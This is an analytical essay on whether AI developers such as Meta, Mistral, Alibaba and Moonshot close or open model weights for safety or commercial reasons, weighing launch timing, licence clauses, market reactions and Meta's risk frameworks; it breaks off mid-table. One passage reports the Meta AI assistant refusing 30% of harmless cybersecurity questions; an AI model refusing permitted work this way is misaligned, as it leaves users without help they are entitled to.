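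Alibaba has published the weights of its main Qwen models since August 2023, but has sold its top models, called Max, only through its API. It launched Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025, 22 days before a quarterly report, and Qwen3-Max on 5 September 2025, a week after one. Both dates match, but two random days would both match 43% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Alibaba was thinking of its shareholders. Counting rivals' releases as events to match would make chance matches even more likely. DeepSeek published its R1 model nine days before Qwen2.5-Max, which is a more plausible reason for launching during the Lunar New Year holiday than a report three weeks away.

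Alibaba kept every early Max model private, so it probably did not make a separate decision to close the model at each of these launches. It changed its practice in August 2026, when it published Qwen3.8-Max, and again on 16 November, when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. Those are the dates that need explaining.

Junyang Lin, the technical lead behind Qwen, left Alibaba in March 2026. Alibaba released its only open Max model after he left and before the November closure. Anyone who thinks his departure made the company more secretive has to explain why it first became more open.

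### Meta between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

For Meta we know the dates of the announcements but not the date of the decision.

| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Published the weights of Llama 4 |
| June 2025 | Bought a stake in Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang |
| July 2025 | Warned that it would be careful about what it open-sourced |
| 8 April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark closed, with an API preview for chosen partners |
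| 9 July 2026 | Opened a paid API for Muse Spark 1.1 to developers generally |
| 12 October 2026 | Launched Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model |
| 15 October 2026 | Published the weights of Muse Spark Open |

Weiss writes that Meta was originally committed to open-source models and pivoted after it invested in Scale AI. The deal came ten months before Meta launched a closed model. Meta could have decided to close Muse Spark at any time between releasing Llama 4 and launching the new model, a period of 368 days. When the decision lies somewhere in a period of *L* days, any event in that period or within *w* days of either end could count as a match, and the chance becomes

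1 − exp(−(*L* + 2*w*)*r*/365)

For Meta, with a 30-day window, that probability is 0.69 at one event a year and over 0.99 at five. Meta publishes four quarterly reports a year and made at least one very large deal in that period, so some match was practically certain. The Scale deal may have led to the closure, but its coming first is almost no evidence that it did.

The deal and the closure could also share a cause. Kahn reports that Llama 4 was widely panned and that Meta's reorganisation followed. A company embarrassed by its last model might make a deal to bring in new leadership and separately decide to stop showing rivals how it builds its models. The closure could then follow the deal without being caused by it.

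Muse Spark's launch date is a poor guide to when Meta made its decisions. The Next Web reports that Meta delayed the model, then code-named Avocado, earlier in 2026 because it had fallen short of rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Those results helped set the date and have no obvious connection with openness.

We should define events before looking at their dates. For example, if a private API preview counts as the start of Meta's business selling models, that business began on the same day as the closure. If only the public API counts, the gap is 92 days, which is outside even a 90-day window. Both definitions are reasonable, so an observer who sees the dates first can pick the one that suits the argument.

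Meta's return to open weights is a closer match. The Indian Express' *What is the 'Muse Wonder' model* dates Muse Wonder to 12 October, three days before Muse Spark Open. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* gives its price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so Meta was selling a better model when it gave the older one away. Between April and October, Meta launched closed Muse models on six dates: the original Muse Spark, each of its three updates, a pair of image and video models, and the two Muse Wonder models. At that rate of about twelve a year, a random day falls within three days of a launch 18% of the time, so the timing supports the view that Meta timed the release to protect its sales by a likelihood ratio of at most 5.6.

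That figure is too high because we chose the three-day window after seeing the gap. With the 30-day window used elsewhere, the limit is 1.2. Meta had also announced in August that it would publish the weights, so the October timing is evidence about why it picked that week, but much weaker evidence about why it kept the model closed in April.

### Applying the full test to Mistral

Mistral is the best of the three for a proper test, because it has alternated between open and closed models and raised money several times.

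| Date | Investment | What Mistral did with its top models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €385 million | Published Mixtral 8x7B, kept Mistral Medium closed |
| February 2024 | $16 million from Microsoft | Kept Mistral Large closed |
| June and July 2024 | €600 million | Published Mistral Large 2 |
| May 2025 | None | Kept Mistral Medium 3 closed |
| September to December 2025 | €1.7 billion | Published Mistral Large 3 |
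| September and October 2026 | €3 billion | Sold Mistral Large 4 through its API, then published it |

On 26 February 2024, Mistral launched Mistral Large without publishing the weights, and Microsoft announced its partnership with Mistral and investment in the company. The shared date isn't strong evidence that the partnership led Mistral to keep the weights closed. Microsoft offered the new model to its own cloud customers as part of the deal, so the two announcements were really one. Mistral had also been selling Mistral Medium as a closed model since 11 December 2023, eleven weeks earlier, so the partnership didn't start the practice unless the two companies were already negotiating by then.

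To test the general claim that Mistral closes models when it takes investors' money, we need a list of events. Mistral's dated archive of announcements has about 80 posts between September 2023 and August 2026, or 28 a year. If every post counted as an event, a 30-day window would contain at least one 99% of the time, so we count only investments in the company. The archive leaves out the 2023 and 2024 rounds, so a list drawn from it alone would have missed three of the four investments that matter here.

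The test period runs from 27 September 2023, when Mistral released its first model, to 2 December 2025, when it made its new flagship available for download on Hugging Face (Mistral AI, *Mistral 3*). The period covers 797 days and four investments. On nine of those days, Mistral launched a language model that it kept closed: Mistral Medium, Mistral Large, Ministral 3B, two versions of Codestral, Mistral Saba, Mistral Medium 3, Magistral Medium and Devstral Medium.

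| Window on either side | Chance that a random day matches | Matches expected among 9 | Matches found | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 0.6 | 2 | 12% |
| 30 days | 26% | 2.3 | 2 | 72% |
| 90 days | 59% | 5.4 | 4 | 89% |

With the 30-day window, Mistral's closed launches fell near investments about as often as chance predicts. The seven-day window looks more suspicious, but its two matches are the launches of December 2023 and February 2024. The February launch, as noted earlier, was a joint announcement. In December, Mistral announced a funding round one day and launched products the next, including the open Mixtral 8x7B as well as the closed Mistral Medium. If the investors' money led Mistral to keep Medium closed, it's hard to see why it didn't also lead Mistral to keep Mixtral closed.

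The result doesn't depend much on borderline choices about what to count. Mistral also updated two closed models in August and September 2025. Including them gives three or four matches out of eleven with the 30-day window, depending on the exact date of the August update. Chance alone would produce at least three matches 58% of the time and at least four 31% of the time. Including a January 2025 content deal with the news agency AFP adds one match, but it also makes a chance match more likely for every launch. At least three matches out of nine would then occur by chance 57% of the time.

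A more serious problem is that the nine launches probably weren't nine separate decisions. Mistral may have decided once, in 2023, to sell some models and give others away, and then applied that policy. In that case there is one decision and one match, and because a match had a 26% probability of occurring by chance, the likelihood ratio can be at most 3.8. If we again suppose that 30% of commercial closures respond to an event, the ratio is about 1.9, which raises the probability of the commercial explanation from 50% to 65%. That is much weaker evidence than an observer might expect from two announcements a day apart.

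The later history makes the investor theory less convincing. After each of its funding rounds in June 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, Mistral's next flagship model was downloadable, although the licence for Large 2 restricted commercial use. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026) puts the most recent round at around $3.4 billion, far more than Microsoft's $16 million. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral called Large 4 the first milestone under that funding. In the weeks before publishing the weights, Mistral tested the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities. If investors had wanted secrecy in return for their money, they were in the strongest position to ask for it in the 2026 round.

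### Software companies that had no safety argument

We have been guessing how often commercially motivated companies close their products near a financial event, but some older cases let us check. MongoDB and Redis make databases, Elastic makes a search engine, and HashiCorp makes tools for managing computer systems. All four built their businesses on code that anyone could use, then changed their licences to stop rivals, especially large cloud providers, from selling it as a service. None of them claimed that the code was dangerous, so the commercial explanation is about as certain as it can be.

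| Company | Stock market listing or last funding round | Licence change | Gap | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Listed October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months | Kept the new licence |
| Elastic | Listed October 2018 | January 2021 | 27 months | Added an open-source option in August 2024 |
| HashiCorp | Listed December 2021 | August 2023 | 20 months | Kept the new licence; IBM bought the company |
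| Redis | Funding round in April 2021 | March 2024 | 35 months | Added an open-source option in May 2025 |

None of the changes came within 90 days of the event. If half of all commercial closures were timed to a large financial event, four misses in a row would happen only one time in sixteen. The share *a* in the formula is therefore probably below a half, so a match between a closure and a funding round deserves less weight.

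Four companies are a small sample, and we know about them because their licence changes were controversial. The result also depends on which events are counted. Redis tightened the licence on some of its add-on modules in February 2019, within days of announcing a $60 million funding round, and counting that change gives one match out of five. Companies may also tighten their licences in the years after a listing because shareholders expect growing revenue, and all three listed companies here did so within about two years of listing. But if a two-year gap counts as a match, nearly every closure by a company that has recently raised money will match.

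The companies' competitors are a better place to look for the trigger. Each of the four companies complained that others were earning money from its code, and that kind of competition builds up over years, so an observer has no specific date to match. The same may be true of AI developers. A company that slowly loses customers to cheaper hosts of its own model has a strong commercial reason to close the next one, but no press release will mark when the losses became large enough for it to act.

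Elastic returned to an open-source licence after 43 months and Redis after 13. Rivals had responded to both licence changes by developing their own versions from the last open code. Amazon led the one based on Elastic's search engine, and several cloud companies backed the one based on Redis. Once their largest competitors had switched to these versions, Elastic and Redis had less to lose by reopening and more to gain by winning back developers. Both companies closed and reopened their products without any change in how dangerous the products were, much as the developer does in the equations of Xu and colleagues.

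MongoDB and HashiCorp kept their restrictions, so commercial closures don't follow a single course either. An observer could find a commercial precedent whether an AI developer had kept its models closed for years or reopened them after one year.

### What financial markets can and cannot add

Market prices may offer a way around the problem of counting matches, because investors have an incentive to work out what a company's decision means and they react within days. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* measures how interest rates on government debt moved around open and closed model releases, but it does not study the developers' motives.

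The study extends earlier work which found that long-term US interest rates fell around the release of mostly closed models. It covers 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It tracks bond yields (the interest rate a buyer of the bond earns) from 15 business days before each release to 15 business days after. Because these windows often overlapped, the study uses a regression to estimate the average daily change at each position in the window, separately for open and closed releases, while accounting for the general trend in yields. It then adds up the daily changes to get the total movement.

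By the end of the window, the yield on 30-year US government bonds had fallen by about 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and risen by about 0.13 around open ones. If there were no real difference between the two, a gap this large (0.30 points) would arise less than 1% of the time. The evidence for the rise around open releases alone is weaker, with a probability of 6%. Across all releases, the two movements roughly cancel. Models' test scores, their distance from the frontier and the nationality of the open developers don't consistently explain the pattern.

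To check that these movements weren't a fluke, the study applies the same idea as the chance-match formula, drawing 5,000 sets of random dates and measuring how yields move around them. To test the gap between open and closed releases, it keeps the real release dates but assigns them to the two groups at random. The gap stands out from the random results, but the rise around open releases mostly doesn't when the study uses medians instead of averages. Anyone testing a company's closures could use the same method, which is safer than the formula when the list of events is awkward.

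The main weakness is that the yield movements are hard to interpret. By the day before a closed release, the 30-year yield had already fallen by 0.12 of the eventual 0.18 points. News of the release may have leaked, or closed models may have happened to come out when yields were falling for other reasons. The study's causal interpretation depends on release dates being unrelated to those reasons, but the sample is small and companies choose when to launch.

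Even if the effect is real, it is no evidence about why any company closed a model. Bond yields depend on how much growth, inflation and borrowing investors expect across the economy. The study suggests that investors may expect open and closed models to spread through the economy differently, or expect open models to lead more companies to borrow and invest. They would expect the same from a closed model whether its developer kept it private out of fear or for profit, so the effect is equally likely under either motive, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.

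Share prices are more relevant to the question, because they reflect the expected profits of the company that made the decision. The study found that in 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Many of these differences are too uncertain to rely on, and some shrink or reverse in the full sample. Also, most of the releases were of other companies' models, so the results don't show what investors thought of a company's own choice.

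If a company's shares jumped by more than the rest of the market on the day it closed a model, that would show that investors expected the closure to be profitable. It would be weak evidence of motive, because a closure made purely for safety could be just as profitable. A fall would be more informative if the managers kept the model closed anyway, because they would either be acting on something other than profit or disagree with investors about what was profitable. An observer could treat the loss as a sacrifice and ask whether a purely commercial company would have accepted it.

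This test rarely works in practice. It requires investors to learn of the closure on a known day, but Meta's had been hearing since July 2025 that the company might not open-source everything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had no public share price when they made their main decisions. Mistral's valuation changes only when it raises money. It rose from about €12 billion in September 2025 to €21 billion a year later, and between those dates the company went back to publishing the weights of its flagship model. Its investors evidently didn't think open weights would ruin it, but they were also paying for its data centres and customers, and the effect of open weights on the valuation can't be separated from the rest.

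## Reading licence terms

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it usually attaches a licence that sets out what people who download them may do with them. Licences reveal more than launch dates because someone had to decide whom each clause would restrict. But only published models have them, so they are indirect evidence of why a company kept another model closed. They show what the developer tried to protect when it published a model, and we can then ask whether it kept a later one closed to protect the same thing.

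### Sorting clauses by what they restrain

Some clauses restrict competitors. They may require companies above a certain number of users or amount of revenue to get permission, forbid commercial use, ban using the model to train other models, or require successful products to display the model's name. Other clauses restrict harmful use, usually through an acceptable-use policy that lists forbidden activities such as making weapons. A third kind limits the developer's own legal exposure, for instance by refusing the licence to people in a region whose laws concern the developer.

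It helps to sort clauses by who would have to behave differently if the developer enforced them. Some clauses belong in two groups. An acceptable-use policy, for example, restrains users, but it also lets the developer tell a court that it had forbidden the use that caused harm.

The table applies this to eight releases. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that allow commercial use, modification and resale with few conditions.

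| Model | Restrains rivals | Restrains harmful use | Excludes a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission; no training of other language models | Acceptable-use policy | No |
| Mistral NeMo, July 2024 | No (Apache 2.0) | No | No |
| Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | Research and non-commercial use only | No detailed list | No |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission; products must credit Llama | Acceptable-use policy | European Union |
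| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Very large products must display its name | No | No |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | No (Apache 2.0) | Short policy asking users to obey the law | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Larger hosts need an agreement; very large products must display its name | Users must obey the law | No |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | No (Apache 2.0) | Usage policy alongside the licence | No |

### Why a ban on misuse reveals so little

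A licence that forbids using a model to write malware is unlikely to stop a criminal who has already downloaded it, because the developer doesn't know who he is and someone willing to break the criminal law is unlikely to worry about breaking a contract. The ban has more effect on identifiable companies with assets, such as a host that might have to drop a customer. But it loses the developer almost no business, because hardly any honest customer wants to write malware. If nine in ten safety-minded developers and eight in ten commercial ones would attach such a ban, the likelihood ratio is 1.13, so seeing the ban raises the probability that a developer is safety-minded from 50% to 53%.

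Leaving the ban out of a licence is just as uninformative, since a developer worried about misuse may prefer to change the weights, as Meta did when it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. OpenAI attached only a short policy to gpt-oss but tested the larger of the two models for biological risk before release.

Clauses aimed at rivals are better evidence because the developer can expect rivals to obey them. A cloud company has lawyers and publishes accounts, and it can't sell access to a model in secret. These clauses also drive some users to models with simpler terms, and under the usual definition the developer can no longer call its model open source. A company would have little reason to accept these losses unless it had something to protect. That doesn't prove it would close a model to protect the same thing, since a safety-minded company also needs revenue.

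### How Meta's clauses followed its business

Llama 2's licence, in Meta's repository, requires a company to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may grant or refuse permission "in its sole discretion". Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) described the licence as open to everyone except really large rivals and called the number "oddly specific". Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, noted that Snapchat had 750 million users and that analysts expected TikTok to have about 834 million.

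Meta released the model on 18 July 2023, so the clause counted users only in June 2023. It did not apply to a service that passed 700 million users in 2024. It covered only a few companies that were already very large. If Meta had been worried about the harm a very popular product could do with Llama, the clause would also have covered products that grew later, and it would have addressed how they used the model. One analyst told Robison that Meta seemed to want to keep large competitors from benefiting, and another thought the clause would encourage cooperation from partners "too big to sue or buy". Meta declined to comment.

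Another clause in the same licence banned licensees of any size from using Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model". A year later, the Llama 3.1 licence allowed such training as long as the resulting model's name began with "Llama". The 700-million clause remained in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* of September 2024 and its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, with little changed except the name of the model.

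The terms of Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, are aimed at different companies from those in Meta's 2023 licence. Any business that earns more than $20 million in twelve months, counting its affiliates, must sign a commercial licence before it sells access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Developers may train other models on it. In 2023, when Meta's main business was social apps, the clause applied to the owners of rival social apps. By October 2026 Meta had also been selling API access to its own models for three months, and the new clause applied to companies that would compete with it by selling access to the same model.

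Meta's interest in hosts was not entirely new, since a court filing that became public in March 2025 said Meta already took a share of the revenue that some companies earned by hosting Llama. Even so, the change in the clause closely fits the change in Meta's business. A change in the danger would not explain it, because a criminal can use Muse Spark Open as easily through a host that earns $19 million as through one that earns $21 million.

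Meta might use the separate agreement to make large hosts filter requests or report misuse, in which case the clause would be partly about safety. These agreements are usually private, so an outsider would have to ask a host what it had signed, or wait for a lawsuit to reveal it.

### Llama 4 in Europe

Llama 4's acceptable-use policy, which is part of the licence, withholds the rights to its multimodal models from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, meaning it can process images as well as text. End users of products built on the models are exempt, so a person living in Paris may use an app that runs on Llama 4 but may not build one.

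Danger is a poor explanation for the rule excluding Europeans from Llama 4's licence. If Meta thought the model could help someone in Paris do harm, it would have had the same worry about someone in London or New York, and a determined European could download a copy from elsewhere. Earlier releases are stronger evidence. Meta first used the exclusion with Llama 3.2, whose licence denied Europeans the models that could read images but allowed them the small text-only ones. Two months earlier, Meta had let Europeans use Llama 3.1, which included a 405-billion-parameter text model far more capable than any of the excluded models. Meta said at the time that it was holding back multimodal models in Europe because regulation there was unpredictable.

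So fear of the law alone can lead a developer to withhold a model from part of the world. This isn't a safety motive, because Meta's legal worry would have remained even if its staff had judged the model harmless. The ordinary commercial explanation doesn't fit either, since no rival gains from a European researcher's copy.

Muse Glimmer can also process images, but Apache 2.0 grants its rights worldwide, so Europeans may use it. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta had refused to sign the code of conduct for the EU's AI Act and that its tensions with European regulators persisted. Either the particular legal worry had faded, or Meta had become more eager to win back developers and accepted the risk.

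### Moonshot's price for hosting Kimi

Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph. That paragraph requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025). The requirement costs a competitor little money but makes it advertise its supplier.

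The licence for Kimi K3, published in July 2026, keeps the naming duty and adds a clause about "Model as a Service", which means giving customers access to a model that they control through an API or similar connection. A company in that business must sign an agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months, whether or not the revenue comes from Kimi. The naming clause applies the same amount to a single month, so the new threshold is twelve times lower.

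The exemptions show most clearly that Moonshot wanted to protect its API business. A bank of any size may run K3 for its own staff without paying, and a company may build the model into a product as one feature without signing anything. The clause restricts companies that would sell the same service as Moonshot's API.

Moonshot also took on a legal risk to get this clause. Webster and Xu explain in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the US government might struggle to stop American companies from using weights they had simply downloaded. A contract with a Chinese company is a transaction, which the government could block more easily under rules on foreign technology or through sanctions. Moonshot could have avoided that risk by keeping K2's terms, so it presumably expected substantial revenue from the agreements.

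Every explanation based on danger predicts stricter terms on harmful use for K3 than for K2, because K3 is much more capable. But the only addition is a sentence requiring users to obey the law, which they already had to do.

### Mistral's research licence

A non-commercial licence protects revenue but does nothing about danger. Mistral released the weights of Large 2 in July 2024 under a research licence that let people study the model but barred employees from using it in their daily work and companies from testing it for products they meant to sell. Businesses had to buy a separate licence, but anyone could download the weights, including criminals.

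Choosing such a licence shows that a company didn't consider that model's weights too dangerous to publish, or it would have withheld them. It also shows that the company valued business customers enough to accept complaints that the model wasn't really open.

Mistral released NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in the same month as Large 2. The stronger model had the tighter terms, but that alone is weak evidence of motive, because stronger models are usually both more dangerous and more valuable. The two models Mistral launched in October 2024 for phones and other devices are better evidence. It published the 8-billion-parameter model under the research licence and kept the 3-billion-parameter model closed. Both were smaller than NeMo, and nobody had a serious reason to think that a 3-billion-parameter model was more dangerous than the models Mistral had already given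 away. But device makers were likely to pay for models small enough to run on their products.

This is close to the ideal test case of a harmless but valuable model, and Mistral kept it closed. If one in ten safety-minded companies and five in ten commercial ones would have done the same, the likelihood ratio for safety is 0.2, which lowers the probability that Mistral is safety-minded from 50% to 17%. This result applies to Mistral's practice in 2024. In December 2025 Mistral published Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which has looser terms than the licence for the weaker Large 2. By then strong Chinese models were free to download, which reduced both the danger that Large 3 added and the price Mistral could charge for it.

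### When terms tighten with value but not with danger

Several developers now set stricter terms for some of their models than for others. Meta published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Willison called this a "clean" licence compared with those of the Llama models, though Baseten, which sells hosting, says a usage policy also applies. The licence for the much larger Muse Spark Open includes the $20 million clause, and Muse Wonder is available only through Meta's API. OpenAI's terms differ more sharply. Customers of its paid services may not use the output to build competing models, but anyone may train a competitor on the output of gpt-oss.

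If the developers were responding to danger, we would expect the clauses on harm to become stricter for stronger models. A licence could require hosts to verify customers, keep filters on or report attacks. These duties would do more good than a ban addressed to criminals, because they would bind companies that have something to lose. If the clauses on harm stay the same while the clauses on rivals tighten, the licences are following the models' market value. A stronger model may also be more dangerous, but the developer isn't using the licence to address that.

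Qiu and colleagues' equations show why a company that cares only about its payoff might choose a restrictive licence over full openness or closure. Their openness scale runs from 0 to 1, and only a model with no restrictions on use scores 1. Suppose the developer's reputation gain is 0.3, its share of revenue is 0.8, and the hosting cost is 0.1 per unit of performance.

| Initial performance of the model | Almost closed | Three-quarters open | Fully open |
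|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.24 | −0.57 |

For the weak model, partial openness gives the developer only a slightly higher payoff than either extreme, because outsiders improve the model and the developer still collects some revenue. For the strong model, staying closed gives by far the highest payoff. The scale also covers documentation and other components, so a model can be three-quarters open for reasons other than its licence. But the equations produce the same pattern as Meta's releases, even though they include misuse only as the cost of managing it.

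A licence can protect some revenue without closing a model, but a company may still have commercial reasons to keep the weights closed. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed even though it already had a clause that stopped large hosts from undercutting it. As Financial Express describes it, the clause applies only to companies that offer access to others, so a large customer could run the model itself and stop paying Meta. Published weights would also show rivals how Meta built its best model. Mistral's research licence would prevent the loss of business customers who obey it, but it would not hide the methods. Safety would be a more likely explanation for Wonder's closure if the clause protected all of the model's revenue, because commerce would then no longer explain it.

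Alexandr Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie. He didn't mention revenue in that account, but the licence for the model one step below Muse Wonder suggests that Meta was also considering revenue. If three in ten safety-minded companies and five in ten commercial ones would attach a revenue clause to a large open model but not to a small one, the likelihood ratio for safety is 0.6, which lowers a 50% probability that a company is safety-minded to 38%. For the closure of Muse Wonder, the ratio should be nearer 1, because the clause is evidence about a different model.

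### Testing the innocent readings

Lawyers may simply have copied a clause from an old template, which is plausible for text that stays the same from one version to the next. The 700-million clause in Llama 4 is weak evidence of what Meta wanted in 2025, because keeping it required no new decision, and counting it separately for each version of Llama would exaggerate the evidence. Changes between successive licences are better evidence. Somebody at Meta had to decide to relax the training ban in 2024. Moonshot wrote new terms for K3, and Willison (2026) notes that it stopped calling the licence a modified MIT one. It also helps to check whether other developers use the same words. Most acceptable-use policies forbid similar things, but a threshold that catches particular companies is unlikely to come from a template.

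Enforcement also indicates how much a clause matters to a company. If the company never replies to requests for permission and ignores hosts that break the rules, the clause probably mattered less to it than the wording suggests. Sending letters, signing agreements or suing shows that it cares, because each takes time and money.

Moonshot's defenders can say it only wants to recover its training costs. Webster and Xu find this understandable, since training a model like K3 is expensive and the company is expected to go public before long. They add that Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted few users, and that the company lacks the computing power to serve everyone, so it needs other hosts. Cost recovery is still a commercial motive. But a company recovering its costs should license any host that pays and lose interest in the clause once a model is obsolete, whereas a company that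 wants to exclude a rival will refuse that rival whatever it offers.

K3's licence looks more like an attempt to recover costs. Willison found that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already listed seven providers when the weights came out. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts that must share revenue with the developer have less room to undercut it, which would explain the matching prices. But the providers may not have started competing yet. If prices are still at Moonshot's level months later, the revenue-sharing agreements are probably the reason. A company that can earn money from other hosts also has less reason to keep its next model's weights closed, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

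The EU's AI Act is another possible explanation for permissive terms on small models and restrictive terms on large ones. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if the developer charges for them or the model poses systemic risk. A developer can therefore gain the exemption by releasing a small model under Apache 2.0, but not by releasing a very powerful one that way. Meta's terms for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open fit this pattern. Mistral's don't, because it was already separating Apache models from research-only ones in 2024, a year before those duties began to apply. Its two device models were also far too small to pose a systemic risk, so the law gave Mistral a reason to open them.

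## Checking the decision against the company's own risk thresholds

A closed model has no open licence to examine, so the developer's safety policy is the closest thing to a written rule about release. Several companies have set out risk levels, or thresholds, at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. If a company set its threshold before testing a model and the model crossed it, safety can explain the closure without a revenue motive. If the model stayed below the threshold, or the company set the threshold afterwards, the closure needs another explanation.

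Outsiders can check this with five questions:

1. Which policy was in force when the company decided?
2. What did the company measure, and did the results cross a threshold?
3. Did it assess publishing the weights, or only the product it launched?
4. Could people already download comparable models?
5. Does the same rule explain what the company published before and after?

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one weakens the answers to later ones. For example, a rule written after the decision can't have caused it, however carefully the company tested the model. Meta is the best company to try the questions on because it has published two versions of its rules, test results for several related models, and the weights of some of those models.

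### Two versions of Meta's rules

Meta published its first policy in February 2025, two months before Llama 4 (Meta, 2025). The policy described "threat scenarios", such as a small group with modest skills producing a known chemical or biological weapon, and Meta promised to rate its most advanced models by how much they would help someone carry out such a scenario. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that policy on 7 April 2026 and changed what each rating leads to.

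| Rating before safeguards | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (version 2 adds "or lower") | Release | Deploy |

Mitigations are safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring accounts for misuse. The table makes the change look bigger than it was. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that it would not release a "high" model externally, but it also told staff to bring such a model's risk down to moderate, after which it could presumably release the model. Version 2 plainly allows release once the safeguards work.

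Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, the day after the date on version 2. Meta's post that day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version "more rigorous", and in some respects it is. Meta lowered the threshold for a high rating, added the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and promised a safety report with each major release. But it also made a high rating less restrictive, since a model with that rating could now go into its products.

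The two versions also differ on open release. In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". Version 2 omits that sentence and mentions sharing weights only where the framework's own processes allow it. But it is more specific about what an open release requires of staff, who must assume that attackers can retrain the model and must train it themselves in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. In version 1.1 Meta had promised only to take the release plan into account.

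Version 1.1 was the published policy for nearly all of the period in which Meta could have decided to keep Muse Spark closed, but Meta seems to have started using version 2 before publishing it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company gave early versions of the model to a small share of its users before the launch, under version 2's provisions for "controlled deployments". Version 1.1 has no such category.

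For the weights, the order matters less than it seems, because both versions lead to the same answer. Under version 1.1, Meta could not release a "high" model externally. Under version 2, it would have needed safeguards that survive retraining, and Özcan and colleagues point out that users can strip safeguards out cheaply. If Meta learned during training that Muse Spark would rate high, as Alexandr Wang's remark about early training suggests, version 1.1 already barred it from publishing the weights, and the revision allowed it to release the closed product.

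### What Meta measured in Muse Spark

Meta dated its report on Muse Spark 28 April, twenty days after the launch. Before safeguards, it rated the model "high risk" for chemistry and biology, and "moderate or lower" for cybersecurity and loss of control.

The rating rests on two kinds of test. The more general tests ask practical questions about laboratory work, and Muse Spark scored well above the expert baseline, roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta found these results hard to interpret because honest researchers use the same knowledge, so it worked with the company Faculty on 44 further tasks, each representing an obstacle that would normally stop an attacker. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the points and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%. Muse Spark's answers were at least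 "possibly enabling" on 30 of the 44 tasks. Separate consultants reviewed some of its answers and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could lower barriers for attackers.

In its rating, Meta said only that it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. The experts also disagreed about how to design some tasks and about what score would make a difference in the real world. Even so, Meta ran demanding tests with outside specialists, and crossing the threshold gave people inside the company a real reason to fear publishing the weights.

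Meta then required its product to refuse at least 80% of the harmful requests in a biosecurity test called BioTIER, and reported that the product refused 98%. In its fast mode, the Meta AI assistant also refused 30% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the model alone, even though Meta had rated the cyber risk as only moderate. A company indifferent to misuse would have been less willing to frustrate its users this way, though it might have done so to avoid bad press.

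### The release that Meta did not test

Meta said it left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed users would not have access to the weights. It also described the launch as having no API, although selected partners were already trying one, and postponed its full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon, the gravest biological outcome, until a later deployment called for it. These choices suit an app that Meta runs on its own computers, but they also mean that no published test shows what people could have done with a downloaded copy of Muse Spark.

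This omission could have an innocent explanation. Meta had rated the model without its safeguards, which anyone who downloads the weights can largely remove. Once the unprotected model had been rated high, a further test could only have confirmed that publication was dangerous or shown that it was more dangerous than Meta thought, so a safety-minded company might reasonably have stopped there.

A company that had already decided to sell access would have skipped the test too, since it had no plan to publish anything. The omission is slightly stronger evidence of a commercial motive for Meta than it would be for Anthropic, because Meta had published its main models for years and we would expect a safety-minded Meta to begin by asking whether it could publish this one. If five in ten safety-minded companies with that history and eight in ten commercial ones would have skipped the test, the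 likelihood ratio for safety is 0.63, which lowers a 50% probability of a safety motive to 38%.

### Marginal risk

The danger of a model differs from the danger of publishing it. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a dangerous substance. Ten would succeed with books and the internet alone, 14 with the best model that anyone can already download, and 15 with a new model. The new model leads to five more successes than books and the internet alone, but four of those would happen anyway with the existing model, so the marginal risk of publishing the new one is one additional success a year.

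Meta's results allow a rough comparison because Meta gave the same 44 tasks to three open-weight models. It did not name them, but described the best as close to the strongest open models then available. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model was at least "possibly enabling".

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Strongest open model tested |
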